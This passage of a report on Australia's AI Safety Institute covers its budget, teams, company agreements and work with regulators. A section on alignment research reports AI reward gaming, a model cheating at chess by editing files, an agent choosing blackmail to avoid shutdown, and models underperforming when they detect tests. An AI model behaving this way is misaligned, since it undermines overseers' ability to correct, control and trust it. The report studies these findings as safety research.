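- In the week of the announcement, officials would set up a project board and a management team, write a fuller plan and prepare to recruit staff, including the institute's head.
- In December they would begin to bring in technical and other staff, buy and install computer systems, and start building the capacity to test AI.
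- In a later stage, whose dates the department blacked out, they would finish bringing in technical staff and put the testing system into operation.

The project board's tasks included settling the institute's scope, budget and performance indicators, and designing a way to evaluate it. Ministers had therefore announced the institute before officials had finished deciding what it would have to achieve. This often happens when a government wants to make an announcement at a particular time, but it left officials five months to define the institute's work, hire staff and build a testing laboratory.

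Officials also listed what might delay them. For December, they named the number of people interested in the jobs, the training of technical staff, the purchase of equipment and cooperation within the department. For the later stage, they added security. Ordinary office laptops would be unsuitable because testers may have to run an agent that is trying to break into other computers, on a system that keeps it away from the department's files.

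In a February 2026 briefing, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources told Charlton that it expected the institute to have "operational capability" from April. The institute could meet that goal without testing any frontier AI in-house, for example by monitoring news of AI incidents. The briefing's contact officer was the acting head of the AI Governance branch.

The institute took longer to get a permanent head. Henry Fraser, of the law school at Queensland University of Technology, wrote in July 2026 that it had recently gained a general manager. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, identified the head as Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist. Conroy told a forum in Sydney that month that she planned to work on both frontier risks and immediate harms, especially to vulnerable people. Her plan was closer to the broad institute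 that Chaney had wanted than to the specialised one that Saeri and Noetel had wanted.

### What the government paid

Ministers and officials have used slightly different totals for the institute's first four years. The National AI Plan put the amount at $29.9 million, while the department told Charlton in February 2026 that it was $29.8 million. Treasury's *Mid-Year Economic and Fiscal Outlook 2025–26*, the December 2025 budget update, explains the difference. Treasury gave a total of $29.8 million and also listed an amount for each financial year, which in Australia runs from July to June:

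| Financial year | Funding for the institute |
|---|---|
| 2025–26 | $3.6 million |
| 2026–27 | $10.5 million |
| 2027–28 | $7.8 million |
| 2028–29 | $8.0 million |
| Each year from 2029–30 | $7.9 million |

The first four amounts add up to $29.9 million because Treasury rounded each of them to the nearest $100,000. For example, exact amounts of $3.58 million, $10.48 million, $7.79 million and $7.98 million would round to the figures in the table but add up to $29.83 million. The two totals almost certainly refer to the same money.

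Other published figures are less reliable. Weatherall gave $29.4 million, which matches neither total. iTnews' *Gov backs its own AI adoption with $225m* reported nearly $30 million a year for four years, about four times the correct amount, because the journalist mistook the four-year total for a yearly sum.

The budget averages $7.45 million a year over the four years. That slightly understates the institute's usual budget, because the first year's money covered only the period from the December update to the end of June. The average over the following three years is almost $8.8 million. The budget peaks in 2026–27, when the institute would presumably still be buying equipment, then falls by about a quarter and stays at that level.

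If a specialist costs the department $200,000 a year, including pension contributions and office costs, $7.9 million would pay for about 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The institute would have to employ fewer than that, because testing advanced models takes a lot of computing power. The UK institute had more than 100 technical staff when Australia announced its own.

In the same update, the government provided $225 million over four years to help the public service use AI, more than seven times what it provided for the institute. This makes it harder to argue that the government could not have afforded a larger institute, although software for a whole public service would cost more than one branch.

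Treasury also took $147.6 million over five years from other industry programs, mostly from grants to growing companies, and redirected it to other priorities in the portfolio. It said these savings would help pay for a support package for manufacturers, but did not say they would help pay for the institute.

Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* called for a budget of up to $100 million a year to help Australia become a leader in a growing industry. The article called this increase modest, which it was relative to the $735 billion federal budget, but it would have raised the institute's budget to more than 13 times its average funding. The appeal had apparently failed by July 2026, two months after the usual date of the federal budget, when Weatherall still described the funding as roughly $29 million over four years. She added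 that people at the Sydney forum strongly supported a significantly higher budget.

### Comparison with Britain, Singapore and Canada

Governments report their institutes' budgets over different periods, so the fairest comparison is of annual amounts. Chaney and Australians for AI Safety both gave the British figure below in November 2025. Weatherall published the Singaporean and Canadian figures in Australian dollars in July 2026. The conversion from pounds assumes two Australian dollars to the pound, and the last column uses rounded populations.

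| Institute | Reported funding | Average per year | Per resident per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £66 million a year | about A$132 million | about A$1.90 |
| Singapore | A$11 million a year | A$11 million | about A$1.80 |
| Canada | A$50 million over five years | A$10 million | about A$0.24 |
| Australia | A$29.8 million over four years | A$7.5 million | about A$0.27 |

Weatherall also reported that Britain had allocated around A$460 million to its institute in its 2025 spending review, but did not say over how many years. Over three or four years, that would be A$115 million to A$153 million a year, which is consistent with the £66 million.

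The UK institute therefore receives nearly 18 times as much as the Australian one. Some critics compare Australia only with Britain, whose institute is the best funded on the list. Australia's funding is much closer to Canada's and slightly higher per person. Its $10.5 million for 2026–27 is above Canada's yearly average.

Spending per resident measures a country's effort, but some testing costs do not depend on population. Running a large model through 1,000 tasks costs the same in Canberra as in London. On that view, total spending matters more, and all three smaller institutes have to choose a few subjects and rely on partners for the rest. The figures may also cover different things, since one government might count research grants or computing that another pays for from a separate budget.

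Weatherall noted that OpenAI alone spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025. No safety institute could match that, but testing a model costs far less than building one. The gap matters more for salaries, because the company and the institute want to hire some of the same people.

### Working in a policy division

The institute's head holds a Band 1 post, the lowest of the three grades in the public service's senior executive. Officials at this level usually run a branch. The institute's head reports to the head of the Technology and Digital Policy Division. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *2025-26 MYEFO Measures*, a table of spending prepared for a Senate committee, names Writer as the official responsible for the institute's money.

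Writer also approved both of the released briefings about the institute before they went to ministers. If briefings on test results follow the same route, a division head who works on the government's AI policy will see the institute's findings before the minister does and can ask for changes. Such checks catch mistakes and unclear writing, but they also let an official soften bad news.

Public-service rules affect who will work at the institute. The department has to advertise jobs, compare candidates on merit and fit salaries to fixed grades, with limited room for exceptions. Employees must normally be Australian citizens. An engineer at an AI company in San Francisco might have to accept a large pay cut, wait months for a decision and then go through security checks. The British government, by contrast, sought out AI experts and offered them high salaries, which Chaney considered a worthwhile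 investment.

In December 2025 Good Ancestors told Charlton's office that it had asked people in AI safety what would persuade them to join an Australian institute or put them off. Almost 150 had replied, including staff of leading AI companies and overseas institutes. Good Ancestors warned that such people "aren't browsing APS [Australian Public Service] jobs" and that the government would have to approach them directly. Charlton's office had already said that many talented Australians worked in the field and that they needed to be brought home.

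Those rules also have advantages. Open competition makes it harder for a minister to appoint a friend, and conflict-of-interest rules matter because a tester may have worked for, or hold shares in, the company whose model she is testing. The department could also hire outside researchers for particular projects. By July the institute was working with CSIRO and the Gradient Institute, which co-wrote the 2024 proposal.

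### The case for a branch and the case for independence

Creating a branch is quick. The department could set up a project board in the week of the announcement, use its existing lawyers and recruitment staff, and move people from related teams. A statutory agency would have needed a bill, time in parliament and probably a new office. A delay of a year or more would have been a serious drawback for an institute whose main purpose was to keep up with a fast-changing technology.

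A branch is also close to the people who write policy. The two contacts for the November briefing were the department's manager for AI law design and policy and its manager for AI safety and programs. If the institute finds that AI agents often ignore a certain kind of safeguard, the officials drafting a rule about that safeguard may be in the same division. An outside agency might have to publish a report that those officials might not read.

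The main argument against the arrangement is that the same department also promotes AI. It oversees the National AI Centre, which encourages businesses to adopt AI, and its ministers want companies to invest in Australian data centres. Chaney had wanted to keep promotion and safety apart. The government gave the two jobs to separate bodies but left both under the same ministers.

The National AI Centre is the main channel for the institute's advice to business and the public, because the centre already has the contacts and the institute does not run a public advisory service. Officials also planned to align the institute's communications with the National AI Plan. If the institute found that a popular AI assistant leaked customer records while the centre was encouraging small shops to try such tools, the centre would be well placed to warn the shops quickly, but it would also have a reason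 to soften the warning.

None of the released papers shows anyone suppressing or weakening a finding, and by early 2026 the institute had hardly had time to produce one. The concern is about incentives. Ministers promised that the institute would be transparent and publish research, but they could change their minds. An Act could have required the institute to publish its results, given its head a fixed term or made it report to parliament every year. Without an Act, the institute's $7.9 million a year after 2029 is also only a forecast, which any government can reduce in a later budget.

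Chaney described AI safety institutes as independent and the UK institute as the gold standard for resources, but the UK institute is also part of a government department and has no founding Act. Much of its reputation comes from its funding, well-paid specialists and access to companies' models. A larger budget and more freedom over salaries might therefore have improved the Australian institute more than a separate legal identity would.

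The institute's independence became more important in November 2026, when the government proposed penalties for frontier AI companies. Information Age reported that the institute would assess the companies' models from inside the industry department. A company could ignore an advisory report it disliked, but if it faced a large penalty, it would have good reason to ask whether the testers were free to reach a result their ministers did not want.

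## The institute's mandate, teams and first year of work

Officials settled the institute's duties before it had a permanent head. In February 2026 they sent Charlton a briefing that listed three objectives, a matching function for each, and four teams. Kate Conroy took charge in May. In July Charlton said the institute was already testing frontier models with partners. No results from the institute's own tests are known for the period up to December 2026.

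### Three objectives and three functions

In the briefing, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources paired each objective with the work meant to achieve it. In summary:

| Objective | Function |
|---|---|
| Help the government understand new developments in AI and their possible consequences | Monitor AI's abilities, risks and real-world effects, and ways of governing them. Evaluate advanced systems and work with the Network |
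| Help agencies and regulators respond to risks and harms in a coordinated way | Share evidence across government, follow what agencies do about it and look for risks that everyone has overlooked |
| Shape the development, use and governance of advanced AI in line with Australia's interests | Work with experts in Australia and abroad, spread good practice and supply the National AI Centre with material for its guidance |

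Finding overlooked risks may be one of the institute's more useful jobs. For example, if a lonely teenager comes to depend on a companion chatbot, the problem involves online safety, mental health and consumer law, so three agencies could each assume that another was handling it. A body that talks to all three is more likely to notice if none of them is.

The third objective is the hardest to assess because officials did not define Australia's interests. These could include protection from dangerous models, early access to useful ones and foreign investment in data centres. They can conflict, for example if a company that plans to invest in Australia also sells a model that the institute considers unsafe.

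### The four teams

The briefing set out four teams for the institute. To illustrate their work, suppose a company starts selling an AI agent that pays a household's bills and moves its savings between accounts.

- The Emerging AI Risks team tracks new developments, risks and harms. One of its analysts might spend the morning on a research paper about tricking such agents with fake bills, and the afternoon looking for signs that it has happened to anyone in Australia.
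- The Technical AI Safety Evaluation team tests advanced systems and does research on safety. It might build a simulated bank, send the agent several hundred bills, some of them fake, and count the wrong payments. Officials also want it to identify failure modes, the particular ways in which a system goes wrong.
- The AI Risk Advisory team advises agencies and regulators on good practice. It might recommend that a person approve every payment to a new account. It also leads the institute's contact with outside experts and the intelligence agencies.
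- The AI Regulatory Engagement team handles requests from the rest of government. If a financial regulator asked whether the agent was safe, this team would decide how urgent the question was and pass it to the right colleagues. It also follows changes in the law and what regulators do about known risks.

Only one of the four teams tests AI hands-on. The last two spend much of their time with other officials, which makes sense for a body that can act only through advice. But dividing a small staff among four teams leaves few people on each. The institute's budget suggests it has fewer than 40 people, which would mean an average of fewer than ten per team.

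### Upstream risks and downstream harms

The government wants the institute to work on upstream risks and downstream harms. According to ABC News (2026), the National AI Plan defines upstream risks as the capabilities of AI models and the way developers build and train them. Downstream harms are the effects on people once someone uses the AI.

A model that can find unknown security holes in hospital software is an upstream risk, even if nobody has used it against a hospital. If a letting agent's software keeps rejecting applicants who receive a disability pension, that is a downstream harm, and the software may be quite simple.

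The two require different evidence. Testers can study an upstream risk in a laboratory by giving the model copies of hospital software and recording what it finds. To study the rejected tenants' case, the institute would need information about real applications, which the letting agent holds and does not have to share. Complaints to regulators, court cases, surveys and news reports can fill part of the gap.

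Australia's AI Safety Institute says on its *About us* page that its work includes monitoring the use of AI in society and the economy, and that it expects to learn how AI affects families, communities and businesses. The page does not explain where the data will come from. Nobody has to report incidents to the institute, so it will hear mostly about harms that someone has recognised and complained about. It is less likely to hear from a tenant who doesn't know that software rejected her application.

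One possible source of data is the Economic Index, which tracks how people use the Claude models made by the US company Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic promised to share the index with the Australian government, which could use it to see how AI is spreading through particular industries and how that affects workers. But the index covers only Anthropic's products and was not designed to record harm.

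### Kate Conroy and her staff

Conroy started work in May 2026, six months after ministers announced the institute. Ministers did not announce her appointment. ABC News learned of it from two unnamed sources, and the industry department then confirmed it, calling her a "global expert in responsible AI". Her title was general manager, AI governance, and the department said her team was still "working to establish" the institute.

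*Dr S. Kate Conroy*, her speaker biography from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, lists a doctorate in philosophy from Rutgers University in the United States that covered epistemology, cognitive science and applied ethics. Her earlier degree, from Melbourne, specialised in the philosophy and psychology of statistics, which is relevant to the job because much of the argument about AI testing concerns what a score can prove.

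Most of her later work was for governments and the armed forces. As chief scientist of a defence research centre on autonomous systems, she helped write guides to the ethical use of military AI. For the Queensland government she worked on rules for assessing the risks of AI in public services, and she co-wrote a framework that became the national standard for government use of AI in 2024. She also led work on responsible AI at the Royal Australian Air Force, a role she kept after joining the institute, according to Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government’s AI Safety Institute*.

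In the air force, Conroy worked on introducing an AI system aboard the Poseidon P-8A, a patrol aircraft. She described the system as "a helper, not a decider", because it presented data to the crew and left decisions to them. In a 2022 paper, she had warned that handing more military decisions to AI could damage the people who remained involved.

Her background suits the institute's work on public services and human oversight, but gives her less of the standing in Silicon Valley that Noetel had wanted. Other staff may make up some of the difference. In a speech at the AI Safety Forum in Sydney in July 2026, Charlton said the team included people who had worked at the UK institute and at Google DeepMind. He also announced that Professor Paul Salmon would start that month as the institute's Safety Science Research Lead.

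Charlton did not say how many people worked there. A few weeks after Conroy's appointment, senators had asked about the institute's resources at an estimates hearing, where committees question ministers and officials about spending. Dudley-Nicholson reported in *AI on a budget* that Ayres promised more recruits, but her account of the hearing gives no staff number. The independent senator David Pocock asked why ministers had not announced Conroy's appointment and why the institute had so much less money than its British and Canadian counterparts. Ayres replied that those institutes were also part of departments and that Australia's would get "stronger and better over time".

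Recruitment may have been slow for reasons other than money. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reported that respondents to Good Ancestors' poll of AI safety professionals saw Australia's middle-power status as a possible advantage, but warned that too much red tape could put off the best candidates.

### How a small institute can test a frontier model

The cheapest way to test a frontier model is to buy access like any other customer. The developer runs the model on its own computers, and the testers send tasks to the model over the internet and pay for each one. An institute with a modest budget can do this as soon as a model goes on sale.

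A customer sees only the finished product with its safeguards switched on. Suppose a tester asks the model how to make a nerve agent and it refuses. This shows that the safeguards worked for that question, but not whether the model can produce the answer and might do so if someone phrased the request more cleverly. To find out, the tester would need a version with fewer safeguards, and she would need it before release to warn ministers before the public can use the model. The developer would have to consent to both.

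She could also download an open model, as members of the Network did for some of their joint tests. She would then have full control and would not need the developer's help, but the institute would have to provide the computers, and the strongest models often cannot be downloaded.

The target date for in-house testing of frontier AI was 30 April 2026, but in late May a department spokesperson told ABC News only that the institute would be "operational soon". In July Charlton said the institute was testing frontier models "in its first month of operations". The institute therefore probably opened in June or July, though part of the testing system may have been ready earlier.

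Charlton said the institute was testing "with technical partners", but he did not name the partners or models, or give any results. AAP also reported from the speech that testing had begun. The tests may have run on the institute's computers, a partner's, or both, so his statement does not show whether the institute could yet run a full test alone.

The institute's website lists two technical partners but not their respective tasks. They are CSIRO and the Australian Signals Directorate, the electronic intelligence and cyber security agency. The directorate would be the obvious partner for tests of hacking, since its staff know how real attackers work and already have secure computers. CSIRO brings researchers who took part in the Network's joint tests. A small institute gains a lot from such partners, but the directorate keeps many of its methods secret, which could make joint results harder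 to publish.

### The agreements with Anthropic and Microsoft

The institute's website also mentions memorandums of understanding with frontier AI companies. The federal government has published two, one with Anthropic and one with Microsoft. It appears not to have published any with OpenAI or Google, which both build frontier models.

Anthropic's came first. An official emailed colleagues to ask for material for a meeting on 1 April between the prime minister, Ayres, Charlton and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026, request 300524, disclosure log entry 26/108). Amodei wanted to discuss AI safety, future risks and opportunities, and possible cooperation with the government.

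A second release, a meeting brief from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), shows that the department and both ministers' offices had held several meetings with Anthropic to negotiate the memorandum. The brief lists the institute among the teams consulted, along with the National AI Centre and a business grants unit. The contact officer was the manager for AI in government and robotics. The institute therefore seems to have been one of several advisers on an agreement that would shape its own access to a leading developer.

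Ayres and Amodei signed on the day of the meeting. The text, in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026), has one paragraph that mentions the institute. It provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" to improve both sides' understanding of AI's abilities and risks. Microsoft's agreement followed on 23 April, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Microsoft* (2026) is more specific about research:

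| | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges with the institute | New AI abilities, opportunities and risks that matter to safety and national security | Frontier AI's abilities and risks, ways to reduce the risks, and methods for evaluating dangerous abilities |
| Research topics named for the institute | None | Overreliance on AI, emotional dependency and how people behave with companion chatbots |
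| Joint tests of models | No provision | No provision |
| Access to unreleased models | No provision | No provision |
| Legal effect intended | None | None |

Neither text gives the institute a right to test anything, but each allows the parties to make separate arrangements later, which could cover access to a model. A technical exchange could be just a video call in which the company's engineers describe their own tests. The institute would learn something from the call, but it would still depend on the company's account.

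In its announcement, Anthropic went further than the signed text by saying it would share findings on its models' abilities and risks and take part in joint safety and security evaluations. It compared the agreement with its arrangements with institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan, where governments had benefited from early access. The comparison suggests that Australia might get early access too, but Anthropic did not promise it. If Anthropic broke its public promises, the Australian government could complain but could not enforce them.

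Both agreements also cover business. Each company accepted the government's expectations for data centres, and the Microsoft text mentions a $5 billion investment from 2023. Anthropic announced A$3 million in partnerships with four research institutions, to be provided as credits for using Claude, and said it was exploring investment in data centres. In its summary of the agreement, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources welcomed further investment by Anthropic. Both texts sensibly rule out preferential treatment in procurement, grants and regulatory decisions, but the government is still in the awkward position of asking to inspect a company's product while also asking the company to invest.

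Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* reported that rules proposed in November 2026 would require firms to allow independent evaluation of their models. Until parliament passes such a law, the institute can get access to anything beyond the public product only if the developer agrees.

### The loss of access in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, so Australians lost access to two of the newest models. The order was an export control, a rule that restricts what a company may supply to foreigners. It came two days after Anthropic had made Fable 5 public, according to ASPI's *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

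Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all customers, including Americans, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A likely reason is that the order depended on citizenship. An online service can usually estimate which country a customer is in, but it cannot easily tell whether someone in Chicago holds an Australian passport.

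Hyland-Wood, Perrin and Guihot (2026), in *The US government can shut off access to AI at will*, reported that the shutdown happened within hours and without warning, and affected researchers, clinicians and analysts in Australia. It lasted nearly three weeks. On 1 July Anthropic began to restore access after the US Department of Commerce lifted the controls on both models, according to Cyber Daily's *US government lifts access controls on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5* (2026). Information Age reported that Australia regained Fable 5 but not Mythos 5. Both reports can be true, because lifting a legal ban does not oblige a company to offer a model to everyone.

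The order covered two models from one company, so Australians could presumably still use the company's older models and those of its competitors. Some later accounts overstated the loss. The Australian Academy of Science's July statement, *To make AI work for Australia’s interests*, said Australia had been left "without access to frontier AI capability". The academy's broader argument, that Australia needs more AI research and computing power of its own, does not depend on this exaggeration.

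The order came ten weeks after Anthropic signed its memorandum with Australia. The memorandum could not have prevented it, because a company cannot promise access that its own government forbids. It is not publicly known whether the institute had begun testing by then, or whether its testers lost access to a model they were using. If a single order can stop a test halfway through, the institute has good reason to spread its work over several developers and to include open models that it can run itself.

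Closer access meant that the UK institute could tell its government about a model that ordinary customers could not buy. ABC News noted that the institute was among the first organisations to publish an evaluation of this earlier model, Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had held back from public release as too dangerous. Australia may benefit indirectly through its memorandum with Britain, although the British government or the developer could withhold the most sensitive results.

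### What the institute has tested and published

The test results on the institute's website come from the Network's joint exercises. Australians contributed to these exercises, but most of that work took place before the institute existed. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources first published its page on the language tests in February 2025 and updated it on 1 June 2026, which can make the tests look newer than they are.

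As of December 2026, no report has come to light in which the institute, working alone, tested a named model and gave it a score. Such tests may exist, since a government has good reason to keep some of them secret. A detailed account of how a model helped testers plan a cyber attack, for example, could also help attackers. But ministers promised that the institute would be transparent, and it could publish how many models it had tested, and for which dangers, without helping criminals.

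In his July speech, Charlton described two research projects in progress. In the first, the institute is working with the Gradient Institute, an Australian non-profit research group, to study what happens when many AI agents interact. Charlton compared the problem to city traffic, where jams form even if every driver obeys the rules.

Suppose a supermarket's ordering agent and a supplier's pricing agent each behave exactly as their owners want. The ordering agent buys more when it predicts a shortage, and the pricing agent treats a large order as a sign of rising demand and raises the price. If the ordering agent treats the higher price as evidence of a shortage, it buys still more. Neither company has made an obvious mistake, and neither can see the whole exchange. Testing each agent separately would probably miss the problem.

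The researchers are also studying how false information and malicious instructions pass from one agent to another. An agent that refuses a suspicious request from a stranger might accept the same request from an agent it normally works with. The two institutes are developing a framework to describe these risks and provide a basis for future tests.

CSIRO leads the second project, with support from the institute and British partners. The project studies alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and in particular how people can supervise AI that produces work faster than they can check it. An engineer can read a page of code written by an AI, but not the thousands of pages it might produce in a day. She could ask a second AI to check the code, but she would need a reason to trust that AI. This difficulty arose in the Network's tests, where AI judges often disagreed with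 human reviewers. Charlton expected results later in 2026, but none have come to light.

To explain why alignment matters, Charlton gave three examples from other organisations' research:

- In 2016 OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it with points. It found that it could score more by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets than by finishing the race.
- In 2025 researchers told advanced models to beat a strong chess program. One model that was losing altered the files that recorded the positions of the pieces, and it cheated in dozens of games.
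- In another 2025 test, an AI agent managing a fictional company's email discovered that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It chose blackmail in 96 per cent of trials.

Charlton said that researchers had deliberately built the blackmail scenario and that nobody had observed such behaviour in the real world. The 96 per cent figure describes one model in one artificial situation, so it is not an estimate of how often an ordinary office agent would threaten its owner. The result is still a useful warning, because the developers had not intended the model to use blackmail.

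Tests of this kind can also mislead when a model recognises them. In an article on the forum, ADM+S noted that AI systems in some experiments had detected that they were being tested and then performed worse than they could. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently with a customer. To support a good result, the institute would therefore need evidence that the model had taken the task for real work.

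### The dispute over what to study

The institute's small budget has intensified a disagreement about what it should work on. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told ABC News that the safety institute's big challenge would be to offer "meaningful support and advice" with the money it had. He thought it would have to choose its focus carefully.

People who share Saeri and Noetel's preference for focusing on frontier risks worry about AI that escapes human control or helps someone make a biological weapon. A press release from their campaign, published by EIN Presswire, cited leading researchers who put the probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI at 10 to 50 per cent. These estimates are personal judgements, since there are no past catastrophes of this kind to count, and the wide range shows how uncertain they are. But even a 1 per cent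 probability would justify paying some people to study the danger.

An institute is also better suited than most regulators to frontier risks. The privacy regulator can investigate a leak of customer records, but no existing Australian regulator's main job is to find out whether a new model can design a virus. If the institute spent its money on problems that other agencies already handle, the less familiar dangers might get no attention.

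Others want the institute to work on discrimination, scams, privacy breaches, unsafe products and automated decisions that nobody can explain. These harms are already happening, so investigators can check whether their advice reduces them. They also worry the public. ABC News cited a 23-country survey in which 68 per cent of Australians feared losing control over decisions AI makes on their behalf, and 81 per cent wanted stronger rules for organisations that use AI. The survey measures concern rather than harm, but a public body that ignored such concern would struggle to keep support for its budget.

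Charlton tried to accommodate both groups by dividing AI safety into two horizons. The near horizon covers everyday matters such as children's apps, medical devices, workplace surveillance and automated decisions about welfare payments. The far horizon covers frontier risks: AI systems that act with little supervision, the spread of dangerous biological knowledge, chatbots that influence the beliefs of millions, and misalignment. He wanted policy to address both "without letting either one crowd out the other".

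He described the near horizon mainly as work for consumer protection and other regulation, and introduced the institute as the body the government had built to understand the frontier. But in the February briefing, officials had told the Emerging AI Risks team to track both upstream risks and downstream harms. Conroy's plan to work on both was closer to the briefing.

Some everyday harms are hard to understand without technical tests, which weakens the argument for a strict division. An anti-discrimination official can interpret the law on hiring but may not be able to find out why a model gives some applicants lower scores. The institute could help with a few weeks of testing, while police and banks are better placed than AI researchers to deal with a familiar text-message scam. Companion chatbots are also a good subject for the institute, since the Microsoft agreement already provides for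 research on them and their effects depend partly on how developers train the models.

The same reasoning applies to frontier risks. The UK institute has far more staff and better access, so Australia would add little by repeating its tests of the same models and can add more by working on problems other institutes have studied less. Its work on interacting agents is a reasonable choice. That work belongs to both horizons, because a fault that spreads between agents could empty one household's bank account or disrupt payments across the country.

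## How the institute works with regulators that hold the legal powers

The institute has no power to make businesses comply with AI rules, as officials at the Department of Industry, Science and Resources told Charlton in February 2026. An agency with legal powers has to act on whatever the institute learns from its tests. News reports in November 2025 gave a different impression. Pollock (2025) ran under the headline *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance*. AAP's *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards* (2025) called the institute a "national watchdog" and reported that it would make sure businesses did not break AI rules.

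The confusion probably began with the media release in which Ayres and Charlton promised the capability "to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". This could mean that the institute would make companies comply, which would require powers to investigate and punish them. It could also mean that the institute would have the skills to find out whether an AI product breaks the law, and would leave enforcement to others.

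The ministers' other remarks that day fit the more modest meaning. At his press conference, Ayres said the institute would test and monitor AI and advise on law reform and on gaps in the government's abilities. Charlton said it would work "consultatively across the government". Neither minister mentioned investigations or fines, or announced the bill that would have been needed to give the institute power to investigate or fine.

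The policy therefore seems not to have changed when the National AI Plan described it more carefully a week later, but the earlier loose wording had already raised expectations. Pollock reported that Joseph Mitchell of the Australian Council of Trade Unions welcomed a commitment to give the institute the capability to "hold developers accountable". Mitchell also called the institute a tool for all regulators, which is closer to what the government set up.

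### Which regulators can already act

Australia has no general AI regulator, so responsibility depends on what a system does and whom it affects. These are the main bodies:

| Field | Regulator | What it can do | Recent work related to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online safety | eSafety Commissioner | Enforce industry codes and order the removal of some harmful material | Sent legal notices to four companion-chatbot companies in October 2025 |
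| Privacy | Office of the Australian Information Commissioner | Investigate how organisations use personal information and seek penalties | Children's Online Privacy Code, due for registration in December 2026 |
| Competition and consumer law | Australian Competition and Consumer Commission | Sue over misleading claims, unfair contract terms and unsafe products | Sued Microsoft in October 2025 over the sale of subscriptions with an AI assistant |
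| Financial services | Australian Securities and Investments Commission; Australian Prudential Regulation Authority | Supervise banks, insurers and other financial firms, whatever software they use | Guidance on AI in banking, insurance and financial services |
| Medical devices | Therapeutic Goods Administration | Require approval before sale for many kinds of medical software | 2025 review of the rules for medical software, including AI |
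| Workplace safety | Federal, state and territory safety regulators | Inspect workplaces, order changes and prosecute employers | AI safety is a priority of a national forum on AI at work |
| Discrimination | Australian Human Rights Commission | Investigate complaints and help the parties settle, without imposing a result | Government is considering reforms against algorithmic bias |

The last two entries in the final column describe work by the government more than by the regulators themselves.

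The powers differ most in timing. The Therapeutic Goods Administration can examine a product before anyone sells it. Online safety law has mostly responded to harm that has already occurred, as *Australian AI regulation*, by the law firm Lander & Rogers, points out. Discrimination law is slower still, because it usually depends on a complaint from someone who knows they have been treated unfairly.

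A case about an AI product may also have little to do with the model. The consumer regulator accused Microsoft of failing to tell customers about a cheaper subscription without the AI assistant. The regulator's lawyers could argue that case without knowing how the assistant worked. They would need much more technical help to show, for example, that a shopping assistant steered customers towards more expensive goods.

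New privacy rules on automated decisions were due to start on 10 December 2026. Lander & Rogers describe them as mainly about transparency. The rules should make it easier for a rejected tenant to learn that a letting agent uses software, but they do not require the software to be fair.

### From a warning to a regulator's decision

The institute is supposed to connect these bodies with technical evidence. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources described the work in its February briefing, and in practice it would go roughly like this:

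1. A regulator asks for help, or the institute's own staff notice a new risk.
2. The institute sorts the requests by urgency and decides who should deal with each one. Officials call this triage, after the way a hospital decides which patients to treat first.
3. Technical staff test the system or collect evidence from elsewhere, and the institute explains the results to the responsible regulator.
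4. The regulator decides whether anyone has broken the law and what to do about it.
5. The institute tracks whether the regulator or agency has acted to reduce the risk.

For instance, a doctor might complain that her note-taking software added a drug allergy that the patient never mentioned. The Therapeutic Goods Administration could ask the institute whether the fault lay in that product or in the model underneath it. The institute could feed the software recordings of acted consultations and count the invented details. If several products built on the same model made the same mistake, the regulator would know to look beyond one company. The regulator would still have to decide whether the software counted as a medical device.

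Regulators are also meant to report gaps in the law to the institute, which advises the government on changes. In its AI transparency statement, copied by ANU Cybernetics, the industry department describes part of the institute's role as "connecting relevant bodies". That could be as simple as arranging a meeting between two regulators when each thinks the other is responsible.

Tracking is the weakest step because the institute can record that a regulator has done nothing, but cannot set a deadline or overrule the regulator's decision. A regulator might have good reasons to wait, such as thin evidence or a more urgent case, or it might lack staff. If the institute thinks a delay is dangerous, it can take the matter to ministers, although they have limited power to direct an independent regulator.

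Dealing with developers could be another difficulty, because the institute depends on their goodwill for anything beyond public access to their models. A company that lends it an unreleased model will want to know whether the results could reach the consumer regulator, and might share less if they could. But if the institute had to keep the results to itself, it might learn of a fault and be unable to tell the agency that could have it fixed. The government would need to settle this with each developer before testing begins.

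### Why the National AI Centre speaks to business

Businesses with questions about using AI, such as a florist who wants to know whether she may use a chatbot to answer customers, are supposed to ask the National AI Centre rather than the institute. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources expected the centre's existing contacts to help distribute information efficiently and consistently. The arrangement also spares the institute's few specialists from answering thousands of routine questions.

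The centre's guide to AI-generated content, for example, recommends visible labels, watermarks and metadata, which is information stored in a file about where the content came from. If the institute found that a particular watermark was easy to remove, the centre could tell businesses to add a label as well, without their having to read the test report.

The institute can still publish research under its own name. The centre offers voluntary guidance and cannot give a company a binding answer on whether a product is lawful. A bank also gets guidance from its financial regulators, and must follow the law they enforce even if the centre's advice is less strict. Someone harmed by an AI product should normally complain to the company or a regulator, since neither the centre nor the institute can order compensation.

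### A companion chatbot that harms a teenager

In a hypothetical case, a 15-year-old girl talks every night to a companion chatbot, which plays the part of a friend or partner. A small foreign company runs the app on a model rented from a large US developer. After a few months, the chatbot is telling her that nobody else understands her. When she mentions hurting herself, it does not suggest that she talk to anyone. She stops seeing her friends and ends up in hospital, where her parents find the messages.

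Under the law in force in 2026, several regulators could look into part of the case:

- The eSafety Commissioner could check whether the app had broken the online safety codes, which already cover some AI services.
- The Information Commissioner could ask what the company had done with the girl's messages.
- The consumer regulator could sue if the company had advertised the app as safe for teenagers.
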